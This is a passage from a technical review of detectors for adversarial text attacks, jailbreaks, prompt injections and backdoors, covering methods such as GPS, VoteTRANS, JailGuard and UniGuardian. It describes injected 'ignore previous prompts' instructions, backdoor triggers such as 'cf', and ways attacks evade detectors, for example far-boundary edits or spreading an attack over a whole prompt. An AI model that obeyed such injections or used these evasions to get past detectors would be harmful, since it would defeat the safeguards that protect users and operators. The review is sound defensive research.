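Tuck and Verma first checked that attacked and benign texts differ in sensitivity. When they masked the words with the largest gradients, mean sensitivity across the 18 combinations was 0.028 for attacked texts and 0.014 for benign ones. They also tried choosing words with two rankings based on attention (how the model weighs tokens against one another) and choosing 20 words at random. Attacked texts were 1.84 to 1.93 times as sensitive as benign ones, depending on the method, with an overall average of 1.89. The ratio for random words was 1.88.

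The result for random words suggests that the whole text has become unstable, not just the words the attacker changed. In a film review of 215 words, 20 words chosen at random will usually miss most of the altered ones. Tuck and Verma present the instability as an intrinsic property of adversarial examples. However, attacked texts were more sensitive in only 88.9% of the experiments, and a signal shared by all attacks would have to appear in every experiment.

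A doubled average sensitivity also doesn't guarantee good detection. The BiLSTM averaged 77.5% accuracy over the 18 combinations when it received scores for random words and 88.5% when it received scores for words chosen by the gradient ranking, although the ratio of sensitivities was almost the same. Against BERT-Attack on IMDb reviews with DeBERTa as the victim, accuracy with random words was 60.6%, not much better than chance.

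It isn't clear why the gradient ranking helps so much. It may mask more of the altered words, but it also gives the BiLSTM real importance scores, whereas random selection gives every chosen word a score of 1. TextShield detects attacks from gradients alone, so some of GPS's accuracy may come from the gradients rather than the movement of the embedding.

### Scores at home and away

In the transfer tests, Tuck and Verma changed the dataset, the attack or the model one at a time. To test dataset shift, they trained on one set of reviews, with all three attacks against RoBERTa, and tested on the other. To test attack shift, they trained on one attack across both sets of reviews and tested on another. To test model shift, they used all the datasets and attacks.

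The table gives F1 scores. The first number in each pair is the score on the kind of data used for training, and the second is the score on the new kind. The fourth column gives GPS's score when it was trained directly on the new kind.

| Trained on | Tested on | GPS | GPS trained on the target | Sharpness | TextShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | IMDb | 0.883 → 0.878 | 0.902 | 0.913 → 0.755 | 0.838 → 0.806 |
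| IMDb | Yelp | 0.902 → 0.855 | 0.883 | 0.886 → 0.765 | 0.822 → 0.848 |
| TextFooler | DeepWordBug | 0.904 → 0.915 | 0.943 | 0.829 → 0.836 | 0.841 → 0.799 |
| DeepWordBug | TextFooler | 0.943 → 0.875 | 0.904 | 0.835 → 0.829 | 0.831 → 0.816 |
| TextFooler | BERT-Attack | 0.904 → 0.839 | 0.844 | 0.829 → 0.839 | 0.841 → 0.794 |
| BERT-Attack | TextFooler | 0.844 → 0.875 | 0.904 | 0.839 → 0.829 | 0.807 → 0.855 |
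| DeepWordBug | BERT-Attack | 0.943 → 0.649 | 0.844 | 0.835 → 0.839 | 0.831 → 0.729 |
| BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug | 0.844 → 0.862 | 0.943 | 0.839 → 0.836 | 0.807 → 0.815 |
| RoBERTa | DeBERTa | 0.886 → 0.827 | 0.852 | 0.835 → 0.758 | 0.835 → 0.822 |
| DeBERTa | RoBERTa | 0.852 → 0.880 | 0.886 | 0.841 → 0.774 | 0.813 → 0.798 |

Comparing a detector's scores before and after transfer can mislead, because some targets are easier than others. GPS trained on BERT-Attack scored 0.844 on that attack and 0.875 on TextFooler, but GPS trained on TextFooler scored 0.904 there. In the opposite direction, the score fell from 0.904 to 0.839, only 0.005 below GPS trained on BERT-Attack. In eight of the ten tests, GPS lost less than 0.03 relative to a detector trained on the target.

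The serious failure was with a detector trained on DeepWordBug and tested on BERT-Attack. It scored 0.649, slightly below the 0.667 it would get by flagging every text in a test set that is half attacks. Tuck and Verma's explanation is that DeepWordBug is the weakest of the three attacks, and training on weak attacks is of limited help against strong ones. But the same detector scored 0.875 on TextFooler, which is also harder to detect than DeepWordBug. The detector may have learned signs of misspelling that BERT-Attack does not leave. For example, a misspelled word often breaks into more tokens than a normal one, which raises its importance score because GPS adds the tokens' scores together.

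The sharpness detector failed on different shifts. Its F1 score on each attack was almost the same whichever attack it had been tuned on: 0.829 on TextFooler, about 0.836 on DeepWordBug and 0.839 on BERT-Attack. This consistency is less impressive than it looks, because tuning could change only a threshold and a few settings. The detector did worse when the dataset changed, because the old threshold no longer suited the new texts. When tuned on Yelp, it scored 0.913 there but only 0.755 on IMDb, where a detector tuned on IMDb scored 0.886. Changing the victim model caused a smaller drop. F1 scores don't show whether the detector still ranked attacked texts above benign ones. If it did, a new threshold might restore much of its performance.

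Sharpness doesn't transfer to every attack either. Zheng and colleagues tested their detector on a version of TextFooler with stricter limits on changes to meaning and grammar. With a BERT classifier on AG News, its AUROC fell from 0.988 on ordinary TextFooler to 0.728 on the stricter version. Both versions swap words, so a detector that seemed to work regardless of the attack can do much worse after even a small change in an attack's rules.

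TextShield's scores mostly fell only slightly, but they started lower, and GPS did better on nine of the ten new targets. Shen and colleagues had not released official code, so Tuck and Verma wrote their own version of TextShield. If their version, like the original, cuts each text off after 128 tokens, it ignores much of an average film review, which would help explain its weak results on IMDb.

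### How much the transfer tests cover

Both datasets used to test dataset shift consist of reviews that average more than 150 words and that classifiers label positive or negative. Mosca and colleagues had tested transfer between reviews and news, but Tuck and Verma did not. They also did not test transfer between long texts and the very short ones on which earlier detectors did badly, or change the attack, dataset and victim model together, though someone deploying the detector might have to.

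Tuck and Verma tested transfer between models on only one pair. They conclude that what a detector learns on larger models transfers to smaller ones, because the detector trained on DeBERTa scored 0.880 on RoBERTa, while the reverse transfer scored 0.827. But part of that gap arose because RoBERTa was easier to protect. Compared with detectors trained on the target model, the transferred detectors lost 0.006 on RoBERTa and 0.025 on DeBERTa. The models also differ in design, so the comparison can't separate the effects of size and design. DeBERTa is only about one and a half times as large as RoBERTa, and the result provides little evidence about models with billions of parameters.

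Tuck and Verma claim that Word-level Differential Reaction overfits to particular attacks, but they did not run it, so the claim remains untested. They chose TextShield and the sharpness detector for comparison partly because these had already beaten older methods. Shen and colleagues reported scores one to five points higher than Word-level Differential Reaction's on word-level attacks, but those scores don't show which detector would transfer better.

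The claim that GPS exceeds 85% accuracy holds on average and in 13 of the 18 combinations. The other five all involved BERT-Attack, four of them on IMDb and AG News, and the lowest accuracy was 75.5%. In all six BERT-Attack combinations, another detector did at least slightly better than GPS. The sharpness detector did best in four and TextShield in two. GPS beat both of them in every combination with DeepWordBug.

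These accuracies would also mean many false alarms. If half the test texts are attacks, an accuracy of 88.5% means the false-positive rate and the share of missed attacks add up to 23%. If the two are equal, the detector would raise about 11,500 false alarms in the earlier example of 100,000 prompts and catch about 88 of the 100 attacks. In one variant, Tuck and Verma replaced the simple gradients with a more compute-intensive calculation. This variant caught 92% of TextFooler attacks on AG News but, judging by its precision, also flagged about 27% of benign articles.

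### Whether detection depends on the type of attack

Tuck and Verma argue that detection is attack-specific by comparing the ability to find the words an attacker altered with the ability to recognise that the text is an attack. They scored each way of ranking words by how near the top it placed the altered ones, then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between this score and detection accuracy. The correlation is 1 if both measures put the experiments in the same order and near 0 if the orders are unrelated.

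| Experiments | Correlation |
|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 0.655 |
| TextFooler | 0.517 |
| DeepWordBug | −0.103 |
| AG News | 0.903 |
| Yelp | 0.723 |
| IMDb | 0.255 |

For the two word-level attacks, finding the altered words was associated with better detection. There was no clear relationship for DeepWordBug, and Tuck and Verma infer that character-level attacks disturb the embedding differently.

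Differences between the datasets may partly explain this. Each attack's correlation pools 24 results, from four ranking methods, three datasets and two victim models. The altered words are hard to find in long IMDb reviews, yet GPS detected DeepWordBug there with about 93% accuracy even when it masked random words. Such results lower the pooled correlation. Within AG News and Yelp, ranking words by gradient instead of at random raised accuracy against DeepWordBug by 11 to 15 points, so finding the right words probably helps on those datasets.

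Ranking words by gradients gave the best or nearly the best accuracy of the four methods against all three attacks, so the results don't show that each attack needs its own ranking method. Against DeepWordBug, the largest advantage of any alternative was half a percentage point, for an attention-based ranking on AG News.

The choice of training attack matters more. The detector trained on TextFooler scored at least 0.839 on all three attacks, while the one trained on DeepWordBug failed on BERT-Attack. The two conclusions are compatible because GPS can work on an unseen attack without retraining if its training attacks were similar enough or varied enough. Tuck and Verma did not train on two attacks and test on the third, which would have shown whether variety solves the problem.

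### Attacks that go past the boundary

GPS and the sharpness detector both assume that attacked text lies close to the classifier's boundary, because attack programs stop as soon as the label flips. When several substitute words would flip the label, Jin and colleagues' TextFooler chooses the one that best preserves the meaning, rather than the one that makes the classifier most confident in its mistake. Zheng and colleagues add that training tends to move ordinary texts away from the boundary by lowering the classifier's loss on them, but doesn't do this for attacked texts.

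An attacker can keep changing a text after the label flips. Yin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ADDMU*, made four attacks continue until the classifier gave the wrong label a probability of at least 0.9, or 0.7 for a task comparing two sentences. They call the results far-boundary examples. They chose these thresholds so that the classifier would be about as confident about attacked texts as about natural ones.

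The extra changes did little harm to the texts, so an attacker can move away from the boundary without much loss of quality. People rated how well the film reviews preserved their original meaning at 3.90 out of 5 with the extra changes, compared with 3.96 for the ordinary attacks, and grammatical errors barely increased.

Yin and colleagues tested several detectors that do not train on attacks, setting each threshold to allow a 10% false-positive rate. The table shows the percentage of TextFooler attacks on BERT that each detector caught, first for the ordinary attack and then for the far-boundary version. SST-2 is a set of short film reviews.

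| Detector | What it measures | SST-2 | Yelp | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | the classifier's confidence | 64.0 → 31.2 | 73.9 → 66.0 | 95.2 → 82.0 |
| RDE | how unusual the text's internal vector is | 62.9 → 31.9 | 72.0 → 31.5 | 96.0 → 71.9 |
| FGWS | the effect of replacing rare words | 62.9 → 61.8 | 67.1 → 72.2 | 83.0 → 84.8 |
| ADDMU | uncertainty when words or neurons are hidden | 67.1 → 62.0 | 78.7 → 72.8 | 99.2 → 97.5 |

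Yin and colleagues overstate the failure of RDE and a similar detector when they describe the results as worse than random guessing because F1 scores fell below 50% on some far-boundary attacks. A detector that flagged texts at random, with the same 10% false-positive rate, would have an F1 score of about 17% on balanced data. RDE's AUROC on the far-boundary reviews in SST-2 was 0.815, which means it ranked attacks above ordinary texts much of the time, but it caught only half as many of them at a fixed false-positive rate.

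Detectors that change the input held up better. ADDMU, Yin and colleagues' own detector, hides random words in 100 copies of the text and measures how much the classifier's confidence in its original answer falls. It also runs the classifier ten times with some of its neurons switched off at random, to see how much the answer varies. It then compares both results with those for clean texts. But on the sentence-pair task, the share of TextFooler attacks it caught still fell from 68.9% to 53.6%.

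Some of the attacks that ADDMU missed may not have been valid, because they changed the true sentiment of the text. BAE, which uses a language model to generate substitutes, changed "bright" to "bad" in a short review that mentioned a film's "bright sheen". The classifier then labelled the review negative, which matched its new meaning. When Yin and colleagues asked people to label BAE's altered SST-2 reviews, they found that the true sentiment had changed in 60% of those ADDMU missed and 14% of those it caught. BERT-Attack also takes its substitutes from a language model, and Li and colleagues had to filter out antonyms in sentiment tasks because BERT does not distinguish them from synonyms. Changes of meaning might therefore explain part of GPS's difficulty with BERT-Attack.

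Tuck and Verma did not test GPS on far-boundary examples. Masking might protect GPS, as it seems to protect ADDMU, because a text can have an unstable embedding even when the classifier is confident. But GPS also relies on the gradient of the loss for the predicted label, which shrinks as the classifier's confidence approaches 100%. An ordinary TextFooler attack leaves the classifier unsure and the gradients large, while a far-boundary attack would produce gradients that more closely resemble those of a benign text. The gradients might then no longer help the BiLSTM detect the attack, even if the sensitivities, its other input, stayed high.

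## Detectors that are trained on no attacks

Guided Perturbation Sensitivity failed on BERT-Attack when it was trained only on an attack that misspells words. A detector that never trains on attacks can't fail in this way, because it has no attack to overfit to. Its users also don't have to collect new labelled attacks for every victim model and every new kind of attack.

A detector trained on no attacks relies on the researcher's general assumption about how attacked text behaves. The usual assumption is that attacks are fragile, so a small disturbance will undo an attack but barely change the model's output for an ordinary text. Word-level Differential Reaction and Guided Perturbation Sensitivity start from the same assumption, but they learn from attacked texts which reactions are suspicious.

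A training-free detector can still depend on known attacks, because its designers have to choose the disturbance, its strength and the threshold for raising an alarm, and may do so by testing options on those attacks. The idea behind the detector may also be wrong for some attacks, and retraining can't fix that because there is nothing to retrain.

### From reference models to mutated prompts

Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2021) proposed *TREATED*, a "universal" detector for text classifiers that works "without making any assumptions" about the attack. They split the victim model's embedding layer, which turns words into vectors, into several parts and joined each part to the remaining layers to make a reference model. The reference models should agree about an ordinary text and disagree about one altered to fool the whole classifier. On IMDb film reviews, with a small convolutional network as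 the victim, TREATED had F1 scores of about 95% against three attacks, one of which only misspells words. With RoBERTa as the victim, the F1 scores against four attacks were between 61% and 76%.

Zhu and colleagues also found that the reference models agreed on 8% of texts altered by the PWWS attack for the convolutional network, and on 50% for RoBERTa. TREATED therefore does assume that a change that fools the whole model will not fool its parts in the same way, and this was often false for RoBERTa.

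In 2023, Zhang and colleagues published a detector based on the assumption that attacked texts lie outside the range of ordinary language. It hides each word in turn and fills the gap with each of three suggestions from RoBERTa, a masked language model, which should bring the text closer to ordinary language. The score is the share of these refilled copies that the victim model labels the same way as the original text. Ordinary texts score close to 1 and attacked texts score lower. Across 48 combinations of dataset, victim model and attack, the detector's best accuracy was 98.4% on news articles, 96.7% on long film reviews and 90.1% on short ones.

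Zhang and colleagues also trained classifiers on attacked texts, with the victim model's confidence in each refilled copy as input. On the news articles and long reviews, these classifiers were at most four percentage points more accurate than the simple score. This supports the training-free approach, since the simple score did nearly as well without learning from attacks.

The detector in *VoteTRANS* (Nguyen-Son, Hidano and colleagues, 2023) makes a set of copies for each word in a text, replacing that word with a different substitute in each copy. The victim model then labels every copy. The detector flags the text if the majority label in any set differs from the label of the input text, or if the vote is tied. In one example, the PWWS attack changes "test wireless public transport" to "tryout radiocommunication public transport", and a classifier's label for the news item changes from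 science and technology to business. When the detector replaces "radiocommunication" with "radio" or "wireless", the label returns to science and technology.

Nguyen-Son and colleagues repeated the experiments of Mosca and colleagues, including the short reviews on which Word-level Differential Reaction did badly. VoteTRANS averaged an F1 score of 93.0%, compared with 85.4% for Word-level Differential Reaction. They got this result by letting a second classifier, usually RoBERTa, vote alongside the victim model. The attacks were not made to fool the second classifier, so it often classified the text correctly. How much it helped depended on the attack. On news articles, with a convolutional network as the victim, adding RoBERTa raised the score from 95.2% to 96.5% against PWWS, but from 66.4% to 80.3% against the misspelling attack of Pruthi and colleagues.

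The fastest of these detectors relies on a single vector. Researchers had found that adding one fixed vector, called a universal adversarial perturbation, to a model's inputs can change its answer for most of them. Gao, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *On the Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Efficient Data-free Adversarial Detection*, compute such a vector δ for a classifier from unrelated text. They then run the classifier on each input x twice, and flag the input if the two labels differ:

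f(x) ≠ f(x + wδ)

The weight w makes the disturbance weak enough that most ordinary texts keep their label. Attacked texts tend to lie closer to the classifier's boundary, so more of their labels change. The method, UAPAD, had the best or tied-best accuracy in 15 of 18 settings, all with BERT as the victim model. The two runs can be done in parallel, so checking 1,500 long reviews took 4.6 seconds, compared with 4.3 for classification alone.

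A detector for models that write text must look for something other than a change of label. SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks, makes several copies of a prompt with random changes to the characters and checks the responses for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". If most of the responses contain one, it treats the prompt as a jailbreak. This doesn't work for a prompt injection that asks for something harmless, such as approving a job candidate, because nothing in the original or the copies would trigger a refusal.

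*JAILGUARD* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which comes from a different group than the masked-language-model detector, instead measures disagreement between responses to altered copies of a prompt. JailGuard makes eight copies by inserting punctuation, inserting the string "[Mask]", or translating the prompt into another language and back. It turns each response into a vector and measures its similarity to every other response. It flags the prompt if the similarity patterns of any two responses differ by more than a threshold. It also flags the prompt when every response is a refusal, because refusals resemble one another and would otherwise count as agreement.

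On 4,000 successful attacks against GPT-3.5 and 6,000 benign prompts, JailGuard was right 86.1% of the time, compared with 74.3% for the best version of SmoothLLM. It caught 86% of the attacks, while SmoothLLM caught only 45%. It also raised more false alarms, flagging about 14% of the benign prompts, compared with SmoothLLM's 6%. In the earlier example of 100,000 prompts, JailGuard would raise about 13,800 false alarms. Some false alarms come from harmless requests with many good answers. For example, a request for names for a friendly Telegram group produces different names every time, even when the prompt is unchanged.

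### What they still take from known attacks

VoteTRANS gets its substitute words from an existing attack program, called the auxiliary attack. If the attacker and the detector both use PWWS, the detector can have the same advantage as FGWS, because it draws on the same synonyms as the attack. When Nguyen-Son and colleagues used PWWS to look for texts altered by BAE, the F1 score on long reviews fell only slightly, from 97.7% to 96.3%. On short reviews, the F1 score fell from 79.1% to 65.5%, and the share of attacks caught fell from 81% to 61%.

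How well VoteTRANS works depends heavily on which auxiliary attack it uses. Against PWWS on news articles, without a second classifier, it scored 94.6% with substitutions from TextBugger but 41.4% with those from CheckList, which swaps in neutral details such as other names and numbers. Although the detector has no trained weights, whoever sets it up still has to guess what kind of change attackers will make.

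The masked-language-model detector uses examples of attacks less. Its score doesn't depend on them, but Zhang and colleagues chose its threshold to give the highest accuracy on a mixture of normal and attacked texts. UAPAD uses them least. Gao and colleagues fixed w at 0.5 in every experiment and chose not to search for a better value, although they expected there was one. However, UAPAD assumes that attacks stay near the boundary. Yin and colleagues had already shown that attackers can move away from it with little loss of quality, and UAPAD's published tests don't include such attacks.

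JailGuard depends on known attacks more than its description as a "universal detection framework" suggests. Zhang and colleagues chose its threshold and its mixture of alterations using 70% of their dataset, then reported accuracy on the whole dataset. Most of the test prompts had therefore already been used for tuning, and the test included no new attack types. They warn that JailGuard "may still fail on some unseen attacks" and advise users to retune it for their own model.

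The threshold may matter more than the tuned mixture of alterations. When Zhang and colleagues instead picked alterations at random from all those they had built for text, accuracy fell by 3.8 points, to 82.3%. But no single alteration suited every attack. Replacing words with synonyms worked best for exposing the simplest kind of prompt injection, but worse than most other alterations on jailbreaks made from long templates. Changing a few characters also had little effect on those templates, which still made sense afterwards.

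It is also hard to choose one strength of disturbance that always works. *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) describes a detector that adds noise to the vectors inside a model and checks whether the model then refuses the prompt. Too little noise leaves the response unchanged, too much turns it into gibberish, and the result also depends on which layer and token receive the noise. JailGuard has a similar problem with the number of copies. In a test on 1,000 prompts, raising the number from 2 to 32 increased the share of attacks caught from 66% to 100%, but false alarms also increased, so accuracy peaked at 6 to 14 copies for most kinds of alteration.

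A detector with fixed settings can therefore do very well on one attack and fail on a very similar one. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) reports AUROC by jailbreak template for an open model, Guanaco-13B. SmoothLLM scored 0.93 on one version of a template called "distractors" and 0.53, close to chance, on another. The paper's own detector, FJD, varied less, but still ranged from 0.70 to 0.93 across the nine templates. These differences aren't overfitting in the usual sense, because neither detector was trained on attacks.

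Two of the papers tested attackers who knew about the detector. Nguyen-Son and colleagues ran PWWS against a convolutional network and counted an attack as successful only if it fooled both the network and the detector. On long reviews, the success rate fell from 100% with no detector to 16.4% with Word-level Differential Reaction and 4.3% with VoteTRANS. But PWWS still chose its words in the usual way, and an attack designed around the voting rule might succeed more often.

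One of JailGuard's alterations concentrates on sentences full of frequently repeated words, because long jailbreaks tend to repeat the name of the character they ask the model to play. Zhang and colleagues tried to exploit this by placing harmless text with many repeated words in front of 200 attacks. Detection fell by at most six percentage points, because the alteration still changes some characters at random elsewhere in the prompt. JailGuard checks whether the responses agree with each other, and these attacks did not try to make them agree.

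### How UniGuardian works

UniGuardian, which Lin and colleagues released in 2025 and later revised, comes closest to being a single training-free detector for every attack.

For a prompt of L words, UniGuardian makes n = 2L copies and hides m randomly chosen words in each, where m is L raised to the power 0.3, with a minimum of one. A prompt of 118 words gives 236 copies with about four words hidden in each, and one of 1,235 words gives 2,470 copies with about eight hidden. If the prompt contains k trigger words, the probability that at least one copy hides at least one of them is

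P = 1 − (1 − m/L)ⁿᵏ

With one trigger word among 118, this is above 99.9%, but with only 24 copies it would be about 55%. Hiding more words in each copy would also find the trigger, but it would damage the rest of the prompt. In Lin and colleagues' tests, detection got worse when they hid many more words.

The model then writes its reply to the complete prompt. At each step, every copy receives the token that the model chose for the complete prompt, so all the copies follow the same reply and UniGuardian can compare them token by token. The score of copy i over a reply of T tokens is

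Sᵢ = (1/T) × Σⱼ (σ(aᵢⱼ) − σ(a₀ⱼ))²

aᵢⱼ stands for the logits of every possible next token at step j for copy i. The logits for the complete prompt are a₀ⱼ, and σ rescales both before the comparison. A high score means the hidden words strongly influenced what the model was writing.

Finally, UniGuardian converts each score to a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the prompt's average, and takes the largest as the score of the whole prompt. This measures how much one small group of words stands out from the others. In a question with a planted trigger such as "cf", the copies that hide "cf" should have much higher scores than the rest.

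UniGuardian can in principle detect an injected instruction to do something harmless, because unlike SmoothLLM it doesn't look for refusals. However, it needs the model's logits, so only whoever runs the model can use it. It also takes a lot of computation, because every copy must go through the model. Running the copies alongside the real reply cut the time for one injection prompt from 43 seconds to 15 on a 70-billion-parameter model, but Lin and colleagues point out that the computation stayed the same.

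### What the proposition proves

Lin and colleagues support the method with a proposition about an attacked prompt. Let y be the output that the attacker wants, A a set of m words that includes at least one trigger word, and B a set of m words that includes none. Under certain conditions,

loss(y, with A hidden) − loss(y, with B hidden) ≥ γ

for some γ greater than zero. In other words, hiding part of the trigger makes the attacker's output less likely than hiding other words does, by at least a fixed margin.

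The proof treats the loss as a smooth function F of the logits. Write Z₀ for the logits of the complete prompt, and Δ_A and Δ_B for the changes caused by hiding A and B. A small change Δ alters the loss by about ∇F(Z₀) · Δ, the slope of the loss in the direction of the change. The error in this estimate is at most (H/2)‖Δ‖², where H limits how quickly the slope can vary. Subtracting the estimate for B from the one for A shows that the difference in loss is at least

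∇F(Z₀) · (Δ_A − Δ_B) − (H/2)(‖Δ_A‖² + ‖Δ_B‖²)

Lin and colleagues then assume that this quantity is at least γ, and the result follows immediately. The smoothness condition adds no restriction, since the usual loss for predicting tokens always meets it. The result depends almost entirely on the assumed margin, and they acknowledge that optimising an attack "does not by itself imply" one.

The assumption is hardest to meet when an attack works very well. If the model gives nearly all its probability to each token the attacker wants, the loss is close to its minimum and its slope is close to zero, so the first term nearly vanishes. Hiding a trigger that controls the output also changes the logits a lot, so the second term is large. The condition therefore fails for a backdoor that produces the attacker's output with near certainty, and the proposition doesn't explain why UniGuardian detects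 such backdoors better than anything else.

Detection also requires that no small group of words stands out in a harmless prompt. Lin and colleagues call this an intuition. A request to translate a paragraph into Finnish is a counterexample, because hiding the word "Finnish" changes the whole reply.

### Scores by type of attack

Lin and colleagues tested prompt injections, among which they counted jailbreaks, on four models from three families, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. In three of their five datasets, they made the injections by adding the same instruction to half of the texts, which told the model to ignore previous prompts and print a letter of apology. Their adversarial attack added a tag to the end of a text, such as "#Disappointed" after a favourable comment on a film.

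The table lists UniGuardian's AUROC first and SmoothLLM's second. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, and Emotion contains short texts that express joy or sadness.

| Attack and dataset | 3B | 8B | 32B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection: Prompt Injections | 0.773 / 0.564 | 0.763 / 0.488 | 0.749 / 0.505 | 0.758 / 0.529 |
| Injection: Jailbreak | 0.868 / 0.860 | 0.847 / 0.671 | 0.855 / 0.846 | 0.829 / 0.813 |
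| Injection: SST-2 | 0.805 / 0.860 | 0.813 / 0.657 | 0.779 / 0.628 | 0.793 / 0.637 |
| Injection: Open Question | 0.895 / 0.832 | 0.845 / 0.856 | 0.877 / 0.851 | 0.811 / 0.804 |
| Injection: SMS Spam | 0.802 / 0.738 | 0.812 / 0.552 | 0.854 / 0.761 | 0.804 / 0.649 |
| Tag: SST-2 | not tested | not tested | 0.803 / 0.501 | 0.812 / 0.503 |
| Tag: Emotion | not tested | not tested | 0.753 / 0.495 | 0.772 / 0.501 |

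Model size makes little difference to UniGuardian's performance. Its average on the five injection datasets was 0.83 on the smallest model, 0.82 on the next two and 0.80 on the largest. The method was the same for all four models, which is good evidence that it doesn't need redesigning for a larger one.

It detects injections well above chance, with AUROCs between 0.749 and 0.895, but would be hard to use in practice. If the scores of attacks and benign prompts followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with these AUROCs would catch between 8% and 29% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%.

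UniGuardian had the highest AUROC in 17 of the 20 injection tests, though Lin and colleagues write that it did so "consistently". SmoothLLM did better on SST-2 with the smallest model and on Open Question with the 8-billion-parameter model. On the Jailbreak dataset with the largest model, asking a language model whether to allow the prompt scored highest, at 0.844.

Some of the comparisons are also hard to interpret. SmoothLLM treats phrases such as "I apologize" as signs of refusal, but the added instruction asks for an apology, so a successful injection produces the same phrases. Safety classifiers such as Llama Guard scored about 0.5, but they are meant to detect harmful content, and a letter of apology contains none. Some of them also give only a yes or no, so their AUROC describes a single threshold and not how well they could rank prompts.

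Backdoors gave the best results. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to apologise and decline to answer whenever a prompt contained "cf" or, in other versions, "I watched 3D movies". UniGuardian's AUROC was between 0.936 and 0.999. SmoothLLM scored between 0.96 and 0.99 on the longer trigger when Lin and colleagues had fine-tuned the whole model, but no more than 0.65 on "cf". This is probably because SmoothLLM's random character changes seldom hit a two-letter trigger, whereas UniGuardian hides so many words that they almost certainly include the trigger.

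UniGuardian is well suited to backdoors because the fine-tuning made the model's reply depend almost entirely on the trigger. Without the trigger, the model gives an ordinary answer. Lin and colleagues tested only the 8-billion-parameter model, so these results don't show whether model size matters for backdoors.

The tag attack is an unusual adversarial attack. It changes no existing word, and a reader might take "#Disappointed" to mean the writer didn't enjoy the film, so the model's new label isn't clearly a mistake. Lin and colleagues used tags because searching for altered words with gradients takes a lot of computation on large models. The tags succeeded less than 1% of the time on the smaller models, which is why the table has gaps. UniGuardian has not been compared here with the other detectors on TextFooler or PWWS, so its scores are weak evidence of how well it would detect the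 word-level attacks in the earlier experiments.

Lin and colleagues also removed every attack that had failed to produce the intended output, which makes their test easier than one like Shire and Kim's. When Gao and colleagues added failed attacks to the news articles in the tests of UAPAD, accuracy fell from 94–96% to 86–92%.

The threshold also makes it hard to use one unchanged detector. With the same two models, accuracy was highest at a threshold of about 4 on the Jailbreak dataset but about 6 or 7 for tags on SST-2. Lin and colleagues propose setting the threshold so that the detector flags only a chosen share of a sample of benign prompts. This requires no attacks, but the sample has to resemble the benign prompts the detector will receive, and the process has to be repeated for each new model.

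### When the whole prompt carries the attack

UniGuardian works best when a few words control the output. Suppose someone rewrites a harmful request as a long story in which every paragraph adds a little to the pretence. Hiding eight words out of a thousand leaves the story almost intact, so the model replies as before. None of the copies with hidden words stands out, and the largest z-score looks like that of a harmless prompt. Standardising the scores makes this worse, because even if hiding any eight words changed the reply considerably, all the copies would have similarly high scores and the z-scores would remain small.

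Lin and colleagues measured the effect with AdvPrompter, a program that rewrites openly harmful prompts in subtler forms. With the 8-billion-parameter model as the victim, UniGuardian's AUROC was 0.669, compared with 0.847 on the Jailbreak dataset. The method that asks a language model about the prompt scored 0.812, because the rewritten prompts still mentioned the harmful subject, which UniGuardian doesn't consider. The rewriting was designed to get past filters that look at wording, not to spread the attack's influence evenly over the prompt, although Lin and colleagues describe it as adaptive. An attacker who targeted UniGuardian's score might lower the AUROC further.

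UniGuardian's results on another benchmark, HarmBench, seem to suggest the opposite. Its AUROC on HarmBench's handwritten jailbreaks was between 0.962 and 0.993, far higher than on the Jailbreak dataset. These prompts are coherent English with no obvious trigger, but some may still depend on one decisive sentence, such as an order never to refuse, which UniGuardian could find.

Prompt length may also have helped UniGuardian. It takes the largest of 2L scores, which tends to rise as L grows. If a harmless prompt's z-scores followed a bell curve, the largest would average about 2.8 for a prompt of 118 words and about 3.5 for one of 1,235. Handwritten jailbreaks are often long, so a test that compares them with short questions would favour UniGuardian even if the prompts differed only in length. Lin and colleagues do not describe the benign prompts in this test or report a comparison with benign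 prompts of the same length.

Repeating an instruction should cause similar trouble, because hiding one copy leaves another in place. Lin and colleagues trained a model to respond to either of two triggers, "cf" and "bb", and scattered them through the prompts. UniGuardian still had an AUROC of at least 0.984. But only about a third of the attacked prompts contained both triggers, and in the others hiding a single word was enough to stop the attack. They did not pursue versions with three or more triggers because these made the model worse at ordinary tasks, cutting its accuracy on mathematics problems from about 68% to below 56%.

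That objection applies to backdoors, which somebody has to train into the model, but not to prompt injections. An attacker can repeat an instruction in several places in a document, wording it differently each time, without changing the model. Lin and colleagues say that UniGuardian is not designed for prompts rewritten entirely in another style. For those, they recommend running it with classifiers that check the prompt or the reply for harmful content.

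## A shared pattern in the activations of six language models

UniGuardian looks for a few words that control a model's output, so it can miss an attack that spreads its influence over the whole prompt. A detector could instead look for a change that every attack makes to the model's internal activations. Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025), in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, report such a change in six language models with 3.8 billion to 70 billion parameters, under two very different attacks. They call the change "architecture-agnostic", and it is the strongest evidence that attacks share a signal. But they found it in groups of thousands of inputs, while a detector usually has to judge one input at a time.

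### The shape of a cloud of points

At each layer, a model represents the last token of an input as a vector, often of 4,096 numbers. Fay and colleagues treat this vector as a point in a space with one dimension per number, so a collection of inputs becomes a cloud of points. They describe the cloud using persistent homology, a mathematical method that connects all points within a set distance of each other and tracks how the resulting shape changes as that distance grows.

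Four points at the corners of a square with sides of length 1 are a simple example. At distance 0, the points are four separate clusters. At distance 1, each corner connects to its two neighbours, so the clusters merge into one and the sides of the square form a loop around an empty middle. At a distance of about 1.41, opposite corners also connect. The method fills in a triangle whenever three points are all connected to each other, so the middle is now filled and the loop disappears.

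A barcode records these events. A cluster's bar ends when the cluster merges with another, and a loop's bar runs from the distance at which the loop appears to the distance at which it closes. The square has three cluster bars that end at 1, a fourth that never ends, and one loop bar from 1 to 1.41.

Suppose the corner at (1, 1) moves to (5, 5) while the others stay at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The three nearby points still merge at distance 1, but the distant one joins them only at 6.4. By then the other three are all connected to one another, so no loop forms. The average merging distance rises from 1 to 2.8. Fay and colleagues found the same two changes, later merging and fewer loops, in clouds made from prompt injections.

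### Two attacks

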